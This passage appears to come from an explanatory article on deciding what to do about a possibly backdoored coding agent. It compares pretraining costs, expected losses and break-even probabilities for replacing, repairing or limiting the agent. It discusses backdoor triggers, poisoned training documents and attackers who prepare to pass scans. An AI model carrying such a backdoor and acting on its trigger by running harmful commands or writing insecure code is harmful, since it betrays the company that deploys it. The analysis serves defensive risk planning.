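| Pretrain 4 billion parameters, as Hu and colleagues did | 100 billion | 1,700 | $4,200 |
| Pretrain 8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter | 160 billion | 5,300 | $13,000 |
| Pretrain 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 500,000 | $1.25 million |

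These figures exclude staff, data, failed runs and reinforcement learning, which can cost more than the computing in the table and almost certainly will for fine-tuning.

The cheap pretraining runs in the middle rows wouldn't produce a useful replacement. The clean 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues trained gave exactly the expected shell command for only 11.9% of test requests. Some of its other commands may have worked, but a good open model would still be a better choice. Training a model to match one probably costs closer to the amount in the last row, and the largest commercial models cost far more.

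Almost any company that can run an 8-billion-parameter model can afford to fine-tune one or switch to another. Pretraining a competitive small model is realistic for large firms, governments and well-funded laboratories. Restarting the largest job from a checkpoint 40% of the way through would still leave 60% of the computing, at a cost of $750,000. TechForge notes that organisations reuse public models because training costs are high, so "retrain from scratch" isn't practical advice for most of them.

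### The decision for the coding agent

The company can now compare its options. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- A working backdoor in an agent with full permissions would cost $5 million.
- There is a 1% chance that the uploader planted a backdoor and a 0.1% chance that the base model already had one.
- A repair lowers the uploader's 1% to 0.57%, the estimate that allowed for a prepared attacker, and doesn't affect the base model's 0.1%.
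- The company's own fine-tuning data has a 0.05% chance of adding a backdoor.
- Another supplier's model has a 0.1% chance of containing one.
- With new pretraining, careful choice of data halves the combined 0.15% risk from the base model and the fine-tuning.

| Option | Chance of a live backdoor | Expected loss | Cost of the option | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the agent | 1.1% | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
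| Repair and test it | 0.67% | $33,500 | $15,000 | $48,500 |
| Use the base model unchanged | 0.1% | $5,000 | The lost improvement | $5,000 plus the lost improvement |
| Fine-tune the base again | 0.15% | $7,500 | $20,000 | $27,500 |
| Switch supplier | 0.1% | $5,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Pretrain a new model | 0.075% | $3,750 | $1.25 million | About $1.25 million |

Under these assumptions, the company should discard the agent and go back to the base model. If the uploader's improvement is worth less than $22,500 to the company, it should use the base model unchanged. Otherwise it should fine-tune the base again, provided this gives a similar improvement.

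Pretraining a new model is by far the worst choice, even though it has the lowest chance of a backdoor. It costs $1.23 million more than fine-tuning the base model again and lowers that chance by only 0.075 percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a backdoor could cost more than about $1.6 billion. A backdoor might cost a power grid operator that much, but the operator would also need good reason to believe it could choose pretraining data more carefully than the base model's developer did.

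Keeping the agent can also be the better choice if a backdoor would cost less than about $2.1 million, because the expected saving from fine-tuning the base again is then less than the $20,000 it costs.

If somebody finds a working trigger, the company should try it on the base model. If only the agent responds, going back to the base model is still the best option. If the base model responds too, fine-tuning it again is pointless, and switching to another supplier's model costs far less than pretraining a new one. The base model's developer has a harder problem, because a new training run will reproduce the backdoor unless the developer finds and removes the poisoned documents.

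### When nobody can estimate the chance

The 1% figure for the uploader has no real evidence behind it. The company can instead ask how high the chance *p* of a backdoor in the agent would have to be to justify replacement. Using the earlier symbols, with *q* for the chance in the replacement, *C* for its cost and *L* for the loss:

break-even *p* = *q* + *C*/*L*

For fine-tuning the base again, this is 0.15% + $20,000/$5 million = 0.55%. The company only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below 0.55%.

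The company may not be able to judge even that. Suppose it considers probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible. The expected loss depends on their average, 2.8%, nearly all of which comes from the 10%. When uncertainty covers such a wide range, the highest plausible values dominate the average, which favours replacing the agent if replacement is cheap. To justify keeping the agent, the company would need good reason to rule out the high values, and a clean scan is weak evidence if the attacker prepared for it.

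The base model's risk is just as uncertain, but it hardly affects this choice. The agent inherited whatever was in the base, so the same unknown amount appears in both *p* and *q* and almost cancels out. The base model's risk does matter when the company compares the base with another supplier's model, or decides how much access to give either one.

Some people would ignore probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Replacing a clean agent wastes $20,000, while keeping a backdoored one could cost $5 million, so this rule also favours replacement. But the rule is a poor guide to expensive options, because it would favour spending $1.25 million on pretraining over keeping the agent even if the chance of a backdoor were one in a billion.

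Lowering *L* is more dependable because it works whatever *p* is. Besides a sealed environment and few privileges, Hu and colleagues recommend a list of permitted commands and human approval for risky ones. If these limits cut the possible loss to $50,000, the break-even chance rises from 0.55% to about 40%, and the company could reasonably keep the agent for minor tasks. The limits work well against stolen credentials but not against insecure code, which leaves the sealed environment as soon as an engineer accepts the agent's fix.
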